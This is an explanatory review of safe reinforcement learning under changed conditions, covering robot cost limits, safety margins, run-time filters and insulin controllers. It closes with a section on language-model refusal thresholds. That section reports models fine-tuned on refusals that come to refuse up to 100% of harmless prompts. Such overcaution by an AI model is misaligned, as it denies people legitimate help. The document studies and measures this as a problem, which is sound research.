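| Task | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, adversarial training | Change | Cost under worst errors, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 498 | −11% | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 226 | −35% | 6.6 |
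| Ant-Run | 703 | 596 | −15% | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 275 | −39% | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 358 | −49% | 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 123 | −34% | 5.7 |

Adversarial training sharply reduced the worst costs, although three stayed above the limit. It also reduced the reward in normal conditions by between a tenth and a half. On Car-Run, the adversarially trained car seems to have driven about 11% slower, which would have put it well below the speed limit.

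The two cars had the same cost limit and almost the same cost in normal conditions (0.16 and 0.0), but under the worst errors one reached a cost of 184 and the other 0.04. A developer could not have identified the fragile car from the limit or the margin.

Training with random errors gave much narrower protection. It cut the car's cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0, but the worst errors still raised it to 184.

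### When actions have different effects

A robot with a worn motor may break its safety limit even if it senses its surroundings perfectly, because the same action no longer has the same effect. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured how often this happens. Its five tasks involved balancing a pole, walking or running, and the safety limit allowed 100 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. Policies trained with a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm met that limit in only 51% of tests with altered physics.

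The proposed remedy needs only one training environment. For each movement the robot makes in training, the algorithm considers five altered versions, in which each measured change is up to 20% larger or smaller. It then gives more weight to the worse outcomes when it estimates future reward and cost. With the same limit of 100, this raised compliance from 51% to 80%, roughly halved average cost in the tests, and raised average reward by 8%.

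That gain in reward was measured in altered conditions, where a fragile policy may do its task badly as well as unsafely. It is consistent with the losses from adversarial training on Liu and colleagues' tasks, because their robots lost reward in normal conditions.

Training in many simulated environments helped much only when it varied the same physical property as the tests. Policies trained that way complied in 76% of tests. Policies whose training varied a different property complied in 55%, barely more than those with standard training.

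Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, require policies to meet a constraint under every set of dynamics in a chosen range. The constraint is that a quantity called utility must stay above a threshold, so a higher threshold is tighter. Each update first estimates the conditions worst for reward and improves the policy under those. It then estimates the conditions worst for utility and moves the policy back to where it meets the threshold.

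On three small problems, they compared this method with PCPO, which enforces the constraint only under the expected conditions, and with a method that maximises worst-case reward and ignores the constraint. Only the new method met the constraint on a gambling problem and on Frozen-Lake, a grid world. All three methods met it on the third problem, N-chain.

If a method ignores a constraint and still meets it, the constraint is probably slack. The results on the three problems are therefore consistent with the delivery-route calculation, where a slack limit leaves room for some changes and a binding one leaves none. But each problem has only one threshold, so the results don't show what would happen if the threshold changed on a single problem, or how a tight binding constraint compares with a looser binding one.

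Sun and colleagues also trained a simulated robot on Point Gather, a collection task with a safety constraint, and tested it with random noise in the environment. Their method met the constraint and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost reached during a run instead of the total. On a task with a two-legged running robot, every method was safe in training. The method trained with disturbances also stayed under the threshold in a disturbed test, and earned the most reward there. The test disturbances were weaker than those in training (strength 1.5 versus 2.0), so the result doesn't show how the robot would cope with harsher ones.

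### Controllers that meet new patients

Differences between people are harder to foresee than changes in a robot's physics that an engineer could measure in advance. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests the effect of such differences using simulated diabetes patients. A controller recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Patients absorb food at different rates and respond differently to insulin, and the controller can't observe these traits directly. A dose that suits one patient may send another's glucose dangerously low.

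Kwon and colleagues used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to train controllers for patients with type 1 diabetes, patients with type 2 who use an insulin pump, and patients with type 2 who don't. Each of these categories included children, adolescents and adults, so there were 72 combinations of algorithm and patient group. Each controller was trained on one patient and then tested on nine others from the same group. The cost limit was always 100.

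The table shows the percentage of time that glucose stayed in the target range. The last column gives the average gain, across the three kinds of patient, from a safety filter that Kwon and colleagues added later. The unfiltered results in that test were slightly different, so the gains and losses are only roughly comparable.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change (points) | Gain from filter (points) |
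|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | +2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | +4.0 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | +7.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | +8.9 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 | +9.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | +6.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | +3.5 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |

A 10-percentage-point drop in time in range means 2.4 more hours a day outside the target range. Kwon and colleagues set targets of at least 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients, but none met either target for unseen patients.

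PCPO is the exception, but a small drop isn't always a good sign. Its controllers kept glucose in range little more than a third of the time even for the patients they had trained on, so their performance had far less room to fall.

Among the other seven, those that did better on the training patients tended to lose more on new ones. They may have adapted too closely to one person. Chance could also play a part, since each result averages only three training runs, and an algorithm that did unusually well on the training patients by luck would tend to do worse on new ones. The pattern can't show whether controllers nearer their cost limit failed worse, because Kwon and colleagues compared them on clinical measures instead of the cost used in training.

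### What a run-time filter recovered

Kwon and colleagues' filter checks a controller's recommendations without retraining it. It works as follows:

1. A neural network uses the patient's recent history to predict how glucose would change over the next two hours.
2. The filter makes this prediction for the insulin doses that the controller rates most highly, each combined with every possible meal size.
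3. If the prediction falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set a little under 180, the filter makes that recommendation much less likely.
4. If glucose is already below 60, the filter overrides the controller, recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin.

The lower threshold of 80 is 10 above the clinical limit, to allow for prediction errors. If the network overestimates glucose by more than 10 at some point in the two hours in at most 5% of cases, a recommendation that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 for those two hours with at least 95% probability. The guarantee holds only if the network is that accurate for the new patient. It also doesn't cover glucose levels between 60 and 80, where Kwon and colleagues switched off the predictive check because small errors caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

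The filter increased time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and patient group. The largest gain was 14.2 percentage points, for PPO-Lag on patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, which raised their time in range to 93%. For type 2 patients without a pump, RCPO and TRPO-Lag gained less than one point. Glucose also became more variable in that group under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, and large swings are themselves a risk.

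A simpler filter with fixed rules often made matters worse. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which could push glucose too low and trigger a meal that raised it again. But the fixed rules sometimes did better than the predictive filter when the controller was very poor, as with PCPO, because the predictive filter mostly chooses among actions the controller was already likely to take.

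### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies discussed here trained policies at several cost limits and then tested them all under the same shift. Researchers have done each half of that experiment separately.

| Study | Cost limits in training | Change in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | Sensing errors |
| *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty* | 100 | Altered physics |
| Sun and colleagues | One threshold per task | Altered dynamics or noise |
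| Kwon and colleagues | 100 | Unseen patients |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 15, 25 and 35 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25%, 50% and 75% of unconstrained cost | None |

Several other experiments come close to testing this. *e-COP* (2024) trained agents at cost limits of 10 and 25, but did not change the environments. *CORMA* (2026) changed the limits instead. It gave an agent trained on a range of limits a new combination, such as a tighter limit on collisions and a looser one on speed. This tests whether the agent can follow new limits, not whether it keeps to old ones in a new environment.

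*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) compares methods that aim for no violations with less strict ones, and tests trained robots under unfamiliar dynamics. The strictest methods often sacrificed reward, while a method called CUP performed its tasks well but frequently broke strict limits. Because the methods also differ in many other ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of strictness.

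The missing experiment would need to compare policies with several limits under the same shift. To separate the effect of sitting at the limit from the effect of how tight the limit is, researchers would also have to include policies with the same limit but different margins. They would need to record how close each policy comes to the edge of the unsafe region, which may matter more than the limit or the margin.

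Even then, a strong shift could give a misleading answer. Suppose researchers trained two more cars on Car-Run, with cost limits of 20 and 80, and each used its whole allowance. If the worst errors made both cars speed for 184 steps, the first car's cost would rise by 164 and the second's by only 104. The car with the looser limit would look more robust, even though both would speed for the same number of steps. Testing smaller errors of various sizes would show which car starts to fail first.

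## Does training to a stricter limit than needed buy lasting safety?

Training to a stricter limit than needed leaves room for cost to rise later, but it keeps a system safe only if the rise is smaller than that room. Researchers call the practice tightening. If a robot's average cost must stay below 25 in use, its designer might train it to a limit of 20. More generally, the designer requires

$$\text{estimated cost}+\text{margin}\le d$$

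where d is the limit that must hold in use. The margin has to cover two kinds of error. The estimate may be too low because it comes from a limited number of runs, and cost may rise because conditions change. More training data reduces sampling error, but it can't show how much cost will rise in conditions that the data doesn't include.

Most research on tightening and its alternatives measures cost under training conditions, so it provides evidence about behaviour. The work on run-time filters, described below, also tests robustness.

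### A margin for limited data

Suppose a designer measures the total cost of n independent runs, each between 0 and R. Let Ĵ be the average of these costs and J the policy's true average cost. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that Ĵ is too low by t or more:

$$P(J-\hat J\ge t)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,t^2}{2\sigma^2+\tfrac{2}{3}Rt}\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of cost between runs. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives a margin of at most

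$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2R\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}$$

The designer doesn't know σ² and has to use the variance S² of the sample, which may also be too low. Allowing for this gives the slightly larger margin that Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, use:

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

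The table applies this formula to costs between 0 and 200 with a standard deviation of 30, a failure probability of 5% and a real limit of 25.

| Runs | Margin β | Highest estimated cost that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.5 | none |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 20.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 24.0 |

With 100 runs, the margin is larger than the limit, so no policy with that spread of costs could pass. When there are many runs, the first term makes up most of the margin, so halving the margin takes about four times as much data.

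### A margin for changed conditions

Let ε be the largest rise in average cost that the designer wants to allow for between training and use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cost in use is at most Ĵ + β + ε, so the policy has to satisfy

$$\hat J+\beta+\varepsilon\le d$$

Choosing ε requires an assumption about what will change. If every cost might rise by 20%, a policy with a limit of 25 needs a true training cost of at most 25/1.2, or about 20.8. If each run's cost might rise by one unit, a training cost of 24 is low enough.

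A designer who can't be that specific needs a much larger margin. Suppose each step costs at most 1, and the probability of any set of states and actions at that step differs by at most τ between training and use. The average cost of a 1,000-step run can then rise by up to 1,000τ. A τ of only 0.025 gives an ε of 25, which is the entire limit.

### Testing the two terms

Lim and Yoo tested both terms in simulations that run thousands of copies of an environment in parallel. CPO updated the policy after only 10 steps in each copy, although a full run lasts 1,000. To estimate the cost of a full run, they started the copies at different stages, so that the short segments together covered every stage. But each segment began in a state that earlier versions of the policy had reached and that the current version might rarely reach. Their ε corrects for this mismatch within training, but not for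 a change between training and use.

The ablation added each term separately and then together, on a task where a robot drove to goals among hazards with a cost limit of 25. The table lists reward, then cost, averaged over eight seeds at the end of training.

| Copies | No margin | ε only | β only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.6, 27.1 | 12.9, 25.8 | 9.6, 17.4 | 7.6, 13.9 |
| 4,000 | 17.3, 26.3 | 16.4, 27.1 | 12.7, 18.2 | 13.4, 20.0 |
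| 8,000 | 21.2, 27.0 | 21.3, 27.0 | 18.7, 22.7 | 18.8, 21.2 |
| 16,000 | 23.1, 25.7 | 23.1, 25.7 | 22.1, 21.9 | 22.3, 22.7 |
| 32,000 | 23.8, 25.1 | 24.4, 25.9 | 23.5, 23.2 | 23.4, 23.1 |

The finite-sample term β brought the average cost below 25 at every scale, while ε alone never did. β reduced reward by 34% with 2,000 copies but by about 1% with 32,000, where the margin was much smaller. Lim and Yoo suggest testing ε again on tasks where the mismatch is greater.

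The number of independent copies mattered more than the amount of data. With both terms in place, running 2,000 copies for 40 steps gave a reward of 16.4, while running 8,000 copies for 10 steps gave 18.8 from the same amount of data. Steps from the same copy resemble one another, and β shrinks only when there are more copies.

These results used costs observed in the simulation. When Lim and Yoo used a cost critic's predictions instead, the policy sometimes exceeded the limit even with both terms, reaching 26.9 with 8,000 copies. The formula for β accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for a critic whose predictions are consistently too low. Adding copies can expose this error, because β shrinks while the error may stay the same.

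The guarantee also applies to each update separately. With a 5% failure probability and 500 updates, up to 25 unsafe policies could pass the test during training, on average.

### Penalties that shrink as a model improves

A uniform margin is the same size in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Model-based methods, which learn a model of what each action leads to and use it to plan, can vary the margin. If the model is wrong, a plan that meets the limit in the model may break it in reality. Cost pessimism guards against this by raising the predicted cost of an action, and raises it more where data is scarce.

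Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their method CAP. In a small environment, it replaces the cost c(s, a) with

$$c(s,a)+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and κ sets the size of the penalty. Four times as many visits halve the penalty.

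Ma and colleagues proved that if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's errors, any policy that meets the limit in the model also meets it in reality. But their formula for a guaranteed penalty is very conservative. With 64 states, 4 actions and a failure probability of 5%, its bound on the model's error is still 0.89 after 100 visits to a state–action pair, although the error can't exceed 1. Penalties this large can rule out every policy. In practice, CAP raises the penalty weight κ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

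In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP never broke the limit during training and came close to the best possible reward. Versions with a fixed κ met the limit on average but kept accumulating violations. The same κ was too small for some worlds and too large for others, which is a problem for any margin that a designer sets once and applies everywhere.

CAP also did well on a running robot task where the cost was the robot's speed. With a limit of 152, it reached a cost of 144 and a reward of 1,456, and exceeded the limit in about 2 of 100 training episodes. PPO-Lag reached a reward of 1,437 and a cost of 151, but it needed ten times as much training and exceeded the limit in 108 of about 1,000 episodes. CAP was less successful on a racing task where the car was never supposed to skid. It violated that limit in 93 of 200 training episodes and finished with an average cost of 0.4.

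Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, developed DOPE+, a successor to an algorithm called DOPE. It calculates a cautious cost as

$$\hat g=\bar g+R_k+U_k$$

where ḡ is the average observed cost, R_k allows for error in that average, and U_k allows for error in the model of what happens next. Both allowances fall as the agent gains experience. If the agent starts with a policy that it knows is safe, DOPE+ keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode with high probability.

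An allowance that is larger than necessary wastes reward, so Yu and colleagues looked for a smaller U_k that still gives the guarantee. They reduced the upper bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning, by a factor of about √H, where H is the number of steps in a run. The bound is also proportional to

$$\frac{1}{d-C_b}$$

where C_b is the cost of the initial safe policy. If that cost is 5, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cuts the difference from 20 to 5 and makes the bound four times as large. This fits the slower learning that Jain and colleagues saw under tighter limits, but an upper bound doesn't show how much reward an agent will actually lose.

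Cost pessimism accounts for errors in the agent's model of the environment its data came from. If the floor becomes slippery after training, the visit counts stay the same and the penalty stays small, even though the model is now wrong. CAP could raise κ if it kept learning in the new conditions, but only after the cost had exceeded the limit.

### Limits on the worst runs

Instead of choosing a margin for the average, a designer can put the limit on the worst runs. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limits the average cost of the worst α share of runs. If costs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the requirement is

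$$\mu+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma\le d$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it below a given point. For the worst 10%, the multiple of σ is 1.75. With a limit of 25, a policy with a standard deviation of 5 can have an average cost of up to 16.2, while one with a standard deviation of 10 can have only 7.5. The requirement therefore works like a tightened average limit whose margin depends on how much the policy's costs vary.

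Yang illustrates the problem with an agent that has two chances to move in each run. Each move adds 1 to both reward and cost, and the cost limit is 1.8. Moving with 90% probability each time meets the limit on average, but 81% of runs have a cost of 2. If the limit applied to the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, the agent could move once in every run and a second time in 8% of them. Its average reward would fall from 1.8 to 1.08.

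The bell-curve version can underestimate costs. Yang's alternative estimates the distribution without assuming its shape, and it produces more cautious behaviour.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of runs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour, instead of estimating rare costs directly. Before the comparison, it divides each run's cost by the limit and counts anything above the limit as 1. If the difference from the reference is too large, the method leaves reward out of the next update and only reduces cost. For runs with a cost between zero and the limit, the default reference has a mean of 2/7 of the limit, or about 7 for a limit of 25, so choosing a reference is another way of choosing a margin.

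The table compares SteinGate with CPO, which limits average cost, and EVO, which models the most extreme costs. It gives the share of runs within the limit of 25 during the last fifth of training, followed by the average reward of those runs.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 26%, 19.2 | 99%, 3.7 | 99%, 9.8 |
| CarGoal | 26%, 22.9 | 100%, 3.2 | 100%, 12.7 |
| PointCircle | 78%, 47.2 | 99%, 44.3 | 99%, 46.2 |
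| CarCircle | 58%, 18.2 | 100%, 15.6 | 100%, 16.8 |

SteinGate earned about half as much reward as CPO on the goal tasks, but only 2% to 8% less on the circle tasks. It treats a run with a safety cost of 26 the same as one with a safety cost of 260, so it controls the frequency of violations better than their severity.

Chemingui and colleagues also trained SteinGate on PointGoal with cost limits of 10, 25 and 40. Cost settled below the limit in the runs with limits of 25 and 40, but fluctuated around the limit when it was 10. The "distributional shifts" they discuss are changes in the policy's own costs during training. Neither they nor Yang designed their limits for an environment that changes after training. Such a change could produce high-cost runs unlike any in the training data.

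### Filters that act only near danger

A run-time filter, like the one for diabetes patients, can maintain a margin measured by distance from danger instead of by reduction in average cost. But Kwon and colleagues point out that formal guarantees for filters often stop holding when the environment changes.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* tries to deal with this by learning about the new conditions as the robot moves. At each step, the filter works as follows:

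1. If the robot is more than a set distance from danger, it acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the filter samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It uses the robot's recent movements to adjust these predictions for properties such as friction and mass.
3. It subtracts a margin for prediction error from each predicted distance to danger.
4. It picks one of the safest actions that still pass, or the least dangerous one if none do.

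The margin comes from conformal prediction, which estimates from past errors how large the next one might be. For a 2% failure rate and 99 past errors, the basic version uses the 98th smallest error as its bound. If a slippery floor makes the predictions worse, the margin grows, but CAP's penalty would stay small until further training raised it.

The tests covered eight combinations of robot and task. In training, gravity, friction, mass and two other properties varied between 0.3 and 1.7. Testing used values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles. The filter, together with a training term that discourages unsafe actions, kept violations low and rewards competitive under these conditions. The filter ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, and runs took 5% to 45% longer to compute.

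Every agent in these experiments trained with a cost limit of zero, so the results don't show whether tightening would have helped. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. It bounds the average share of unsafe steps by

$$\delta+\bar\varepsilon(1-\delta)$$

where δ is the failure rate of the predictions and ε̄ accounts for times when the filter finds no safe action. Even if it always finds one, a δ of 2% allows 20 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. The paper warns that people may trust the filter too much in conditions that its training data doesn't cover.

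*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses another weakness of filters, which is that a robot can be clear of every obstacle but moving too fast to stop in time. Before each command, SAFTER predicts the path the robot would take over the next four seconds if it started braking. It checks 20 moments along that path against up to 120 obstacle points from a laser scanner. If the robot could stop safely, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, SAFTER makes the smallest correction that satisfies its safety condition.

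Cinun and Hu trained a simulated four-legged robot on five maps, then tested it on three maps with increasingly unfamiliar obstacle layouts and on two real courses. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Filter that checks only the current state | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
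| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Same braking check, slower calculation | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | not tested | not tested |

The two methods with a braking check did much better than the others, which suggests that the check matters more than how the filter calculates its correction. But in successful simulated runs, SAFTER took 13% to 14% longer than the filter that checks only the current state, and it often made wider detours. All the obstacles were stationary.

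Success also depended on what the policy learned alongside the filter. During training, SAFTER accounts for how its corrections change the policy's commands. When Cinun and Hu removed this information but kept the same filter in use, success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. On the training maps, the SAFTER policy succeeded 95.1% of the time even with the filter off, and 99.7% with it on.

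A filter can also become stricter at particular times. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for changing environments with the threshold

$$\tau=\tau_0-\lambda\max(0,\rho-1)$$

where τ₀ is the normal threshold, ρ is a monitored signal and λ sets the strength of the response. The filter tightens only when ρ exceeds 1, so it need not give up reward the rest of the time. Its guarantee depends on the cost estimates ranking actions correctly by risk, which may be hardest just after conditions change.

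### The case for and against a uniform margin

A uniform margin is attractive mainly because it is simple. A designer can add one to any algorithm by changing a single number, without modeling the environment or running a filter. The margin also reduces the chance that a training run produces an unsafe policy. On Spoor and colleagues' Hopper task, nearly half of the trained policies probably exceeded the limit of 25. Assuming a bell curve with the same spread, an average cost of 14.8 would keep about 95% of them within it.

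A margin may also help stabilize training. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) observe in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that training is often unstable near the limit. Their algorithm uses a gradually increasing penalty to encourage the policy to stay within the limit before it gets close.

But a uniform margin reduces reward in all conditions, including those where it isn't needed. Since the best-reward curve is concave, a margin of m reduces the best reward by at least λ\*m, where λ\* is the multiplier at the original limit. The loss is largest where the limit is already tight. For the delivery robot, a margin of 0.5 reduces reward by 1 unit at a limit of 1, but by only 0.125 at a limit of 6. Lim and Yoo warn that adding a margin to each of several constraints could restrict learning too much.

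Tightening the limit can even make a system less safe after some changes. With a limit of 1, the delivery robot splits its days equally between routes A and B. With a limit of 0.5, it takes A on 75% of days. If A's cost is then 4 higher than expected, the robot's average cost is 3.5 under the tighter limit and 3 under the original, because the tighter limit made it use A more often.

A lower average cost also doesn't necessarily keep an agent away from the edge of the unsafe region. Liu and colleagues' car had a cost limit of 5 and would have met a limit of 1, yet it failed badly under small sensing errors. Adversarial training produced a far more robust car without lowering the limit.

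## What changes in a language model when its refusal threshold moves?

Tightening a language model's refusal threshold usually makes it answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. Better training can reduce both kinds of mistake, because a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately makes fewer errors at any given level of strictness. Most of the experiments below measured refusals on a fixed set of requests, so they are evidence about behaviour, not robustness.

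### Where developers set the strictness

A robot's designer sets strictness by choosing a cost limit, but a language model's developers can set it in several places, only some of which change the model itself.

| What developers adjust | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Share of refusals among the fine-tuning examples | What the model learns |
| Cost limit in constrained preference training | What the model learns |
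| Cut-off of a separate filter | When the filter steps in, with the model unchanged |

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of good responses. The more of those examples are refusals, the more readily the model refuses. Nobody writes down a threshold, so developers have to test the finished model to find out how strict it is.

Constrained preference training does have an explicit limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). As Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RISA*, the method collects people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and uses them to train a reward model and a cost model. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm, as measured by the cost model, within a set limit. The robot's training problem has the same form,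 with runs instead of conversations, and both use a Lagrange multiplier. If harmful answers score 1 for harm and all other responses score 0, a limit of 0.01 lets the model answer one request in a hundred harmfully.

A filter checks requests, responses or both. Developers can move its cut-off without retraining anything, but a new cut-off doesn't affect how the model responds to the requests that get through.

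### A stricter threshold or better discrimination

Suppose a filter gives each request a harm score and refuses requests that score above a threshold. Harmless requests have a mean score of 0 and harmful requests have a mean score of 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The last row of the table shows a better filter, which gives harmful requests a mean score of 3.

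| Mean score of harmful requests | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Raising the first filter's threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts over-refusal by 24 percentage points but increases the share of harmful requests it lets through by the same amount. At a threshold of 1.5, the better filter misses far fewer harmful requests than the first and refuses no more harmless ones.

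In signal detection terms, d′ is the distance between the two means, and c is the distance from their midpoint to the threshold. In the first three rows, c is −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the strictest setting has the lowest value.

The tradeoff of lowering a refusal threshold looks worse when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, lowering the first filter's threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 stops about 24 more harmful requests but refuses about 2,400 more harmless ones.

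### Training on refusals

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) changed the strictness of five language models that can answer in Arabic and tested each version on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. An automatic judge decided which responses were refusals.

They first fine-tuned the models on refusals alone. The table shows what happened to two of them.

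| Training steps | Qwen 7B, harmless refused | Qwen 7B, harmful refused | ALLaM, harmless refused | ALLaM, harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 74.2% | 30.0% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 15 | 38.6% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 30 | 85.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Each step used 32 examples, so 320 refusals were enough to make ALLaM refuse almost everything. Llama and Fanar reached that point just as quickly. The two Qwen models took longer, but both were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 30.

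Between steps 10 and 20, Qwen 7B became much stricter but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its c fell from −0.25 to −1.57, while its d′ stayed at about 2.3.

### Mixing refusals with helpful answers

Adding helpful answers to the training data prevented the collapse. The table shows the results for two models, with d′ and c calculated from the refusal rates.

| Model | Refusals in the mix | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | d′ | c |
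|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | No fine-tuning | 8.3% | 69.9% | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 7B | 5% | 18.8% | 92.0% | 2.3 | −0.26 |
| Qwen 7B | 20% | 27.8% | 95.8% | 2.3 | −0.57 |
| Qwen 7B | 30% | 30.6% | 96.0% | 2.3 | −0.62 |
| Fanar | No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 74.7% | 1.2 | −0.05 |
| Fanar | 5% | 8.6% | 79.0% | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fanar | 20% | 13.3% | 86.8% | 2.2 | 0.00 |
| Fanar | 25% | 14.9% | 88.2% | 2.2 | −0.07 |

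Both models discriminated better after fine-tuning on the mix with the fewest refusals. Fanar refused more harmful prompts and far fewer harmless ones. Adding more refusals made the models stricter but barely changed d′. The other three models followed the same pattern, with d′ varying by less than 0.2 across their mixes.

Zbib and colleagues caution that the amount of training differed across mixes, so the share of refusals may not explain all of the change. Training length also mattered. With 30% refusals in the mix, between checkpoints 50 and 200, ALLaM's refusal rate fell from 39.9% to 19.5% on harmless prompts and from 98.2% to 92.4% on harmful ones, while d′ stayed at about 2.3. Developers can therefore change a model's strictness by stopping training at a different point, without changing the data.

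The automatic judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human reviewers on 88.7% of 300 audited responses. On a balanced part of the audit, its labels gave refusal rates of 16.7% for harmless prompts and 82.0% for harmful ones, compared with 23.3% and 76.7% from the reviewers' labels. The models may therefore be worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones than the table suggests.

### A model that sits at its target

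For each model, Zbib and colleagues took the versions that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts and chose the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts. They then tried adding either preference training or a filter. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones.

| Model | Original | Mixed fine-tuning | With preference training | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
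| ALLaM | 19.4%, 86.2% | 16.5%, 92.3% | 16.3%, 88.1% | 16.9%, 89.2% |
| Fanar | 28.8%, 74.7% | 14.0%, 90.0% | not measured | 22.0%, 93.7% |
| Llama | 10.6%, 79.6% | 22.0%, 92.8% | 31.3%, 96.2% | 18.5%, 89.9% |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5%, 71.1% | 22.6%, 92.8% | 17.9%, 86.1% | 14.8%, 82.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3%, 69.9% | 18.6%, 92.4% | 13.7%, 89.5% | 11.6%, 86.9% |

When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, four models passed the 90% target every time. Fanar passed twice and averaged 89.95%, so the researchers call it "threshold-sensitive". The threshold here is the study's own target, not a cut-off inside the model. Fanar's refusals of harmful prompts varied by only 0.41 percentage points between runs, at the low end of the range for the five models. It failed once because its score was so close to the target, like the robots that use up their whole cost limit.

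Requiring models to refuse 95% of harmful prompts instead of 90% would have led them to refuse more harmless ones. Among versions that met the 95% target, the lowest over-refusal rate was 31.2% for Llama, 30.4% for Qwen 3B and 27.3% for Qwen 7B, each 8 to 9 points higher than at 90%. No version of Fanar met the target. ALLaM's rate rose from 16.5% to 39.9%, but that overstates the tradeoff, because another version narrowly missed the target, refusing 94.8% of harmful prompts and only 24.3% of harmless ones.

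### Preference training and an added filter

The preference training used pairs of responses to teach the models to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer when the prompt was harmful, and a helpful answer to a refusal when it was harmless. Qwen 7B became less strict and distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before. ALLaM refused fewer harmful prompts and gained almost nothing in return. Llama became stricter, even though half of its training pairs discouraged unnecessary refusals.

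In a single Llama run with a different set of harmless pairs, the model refused 74.8% of harmless prompts and 89.3% of harmful ones, so it had lost much of its ability to tell them apart. Zbib and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

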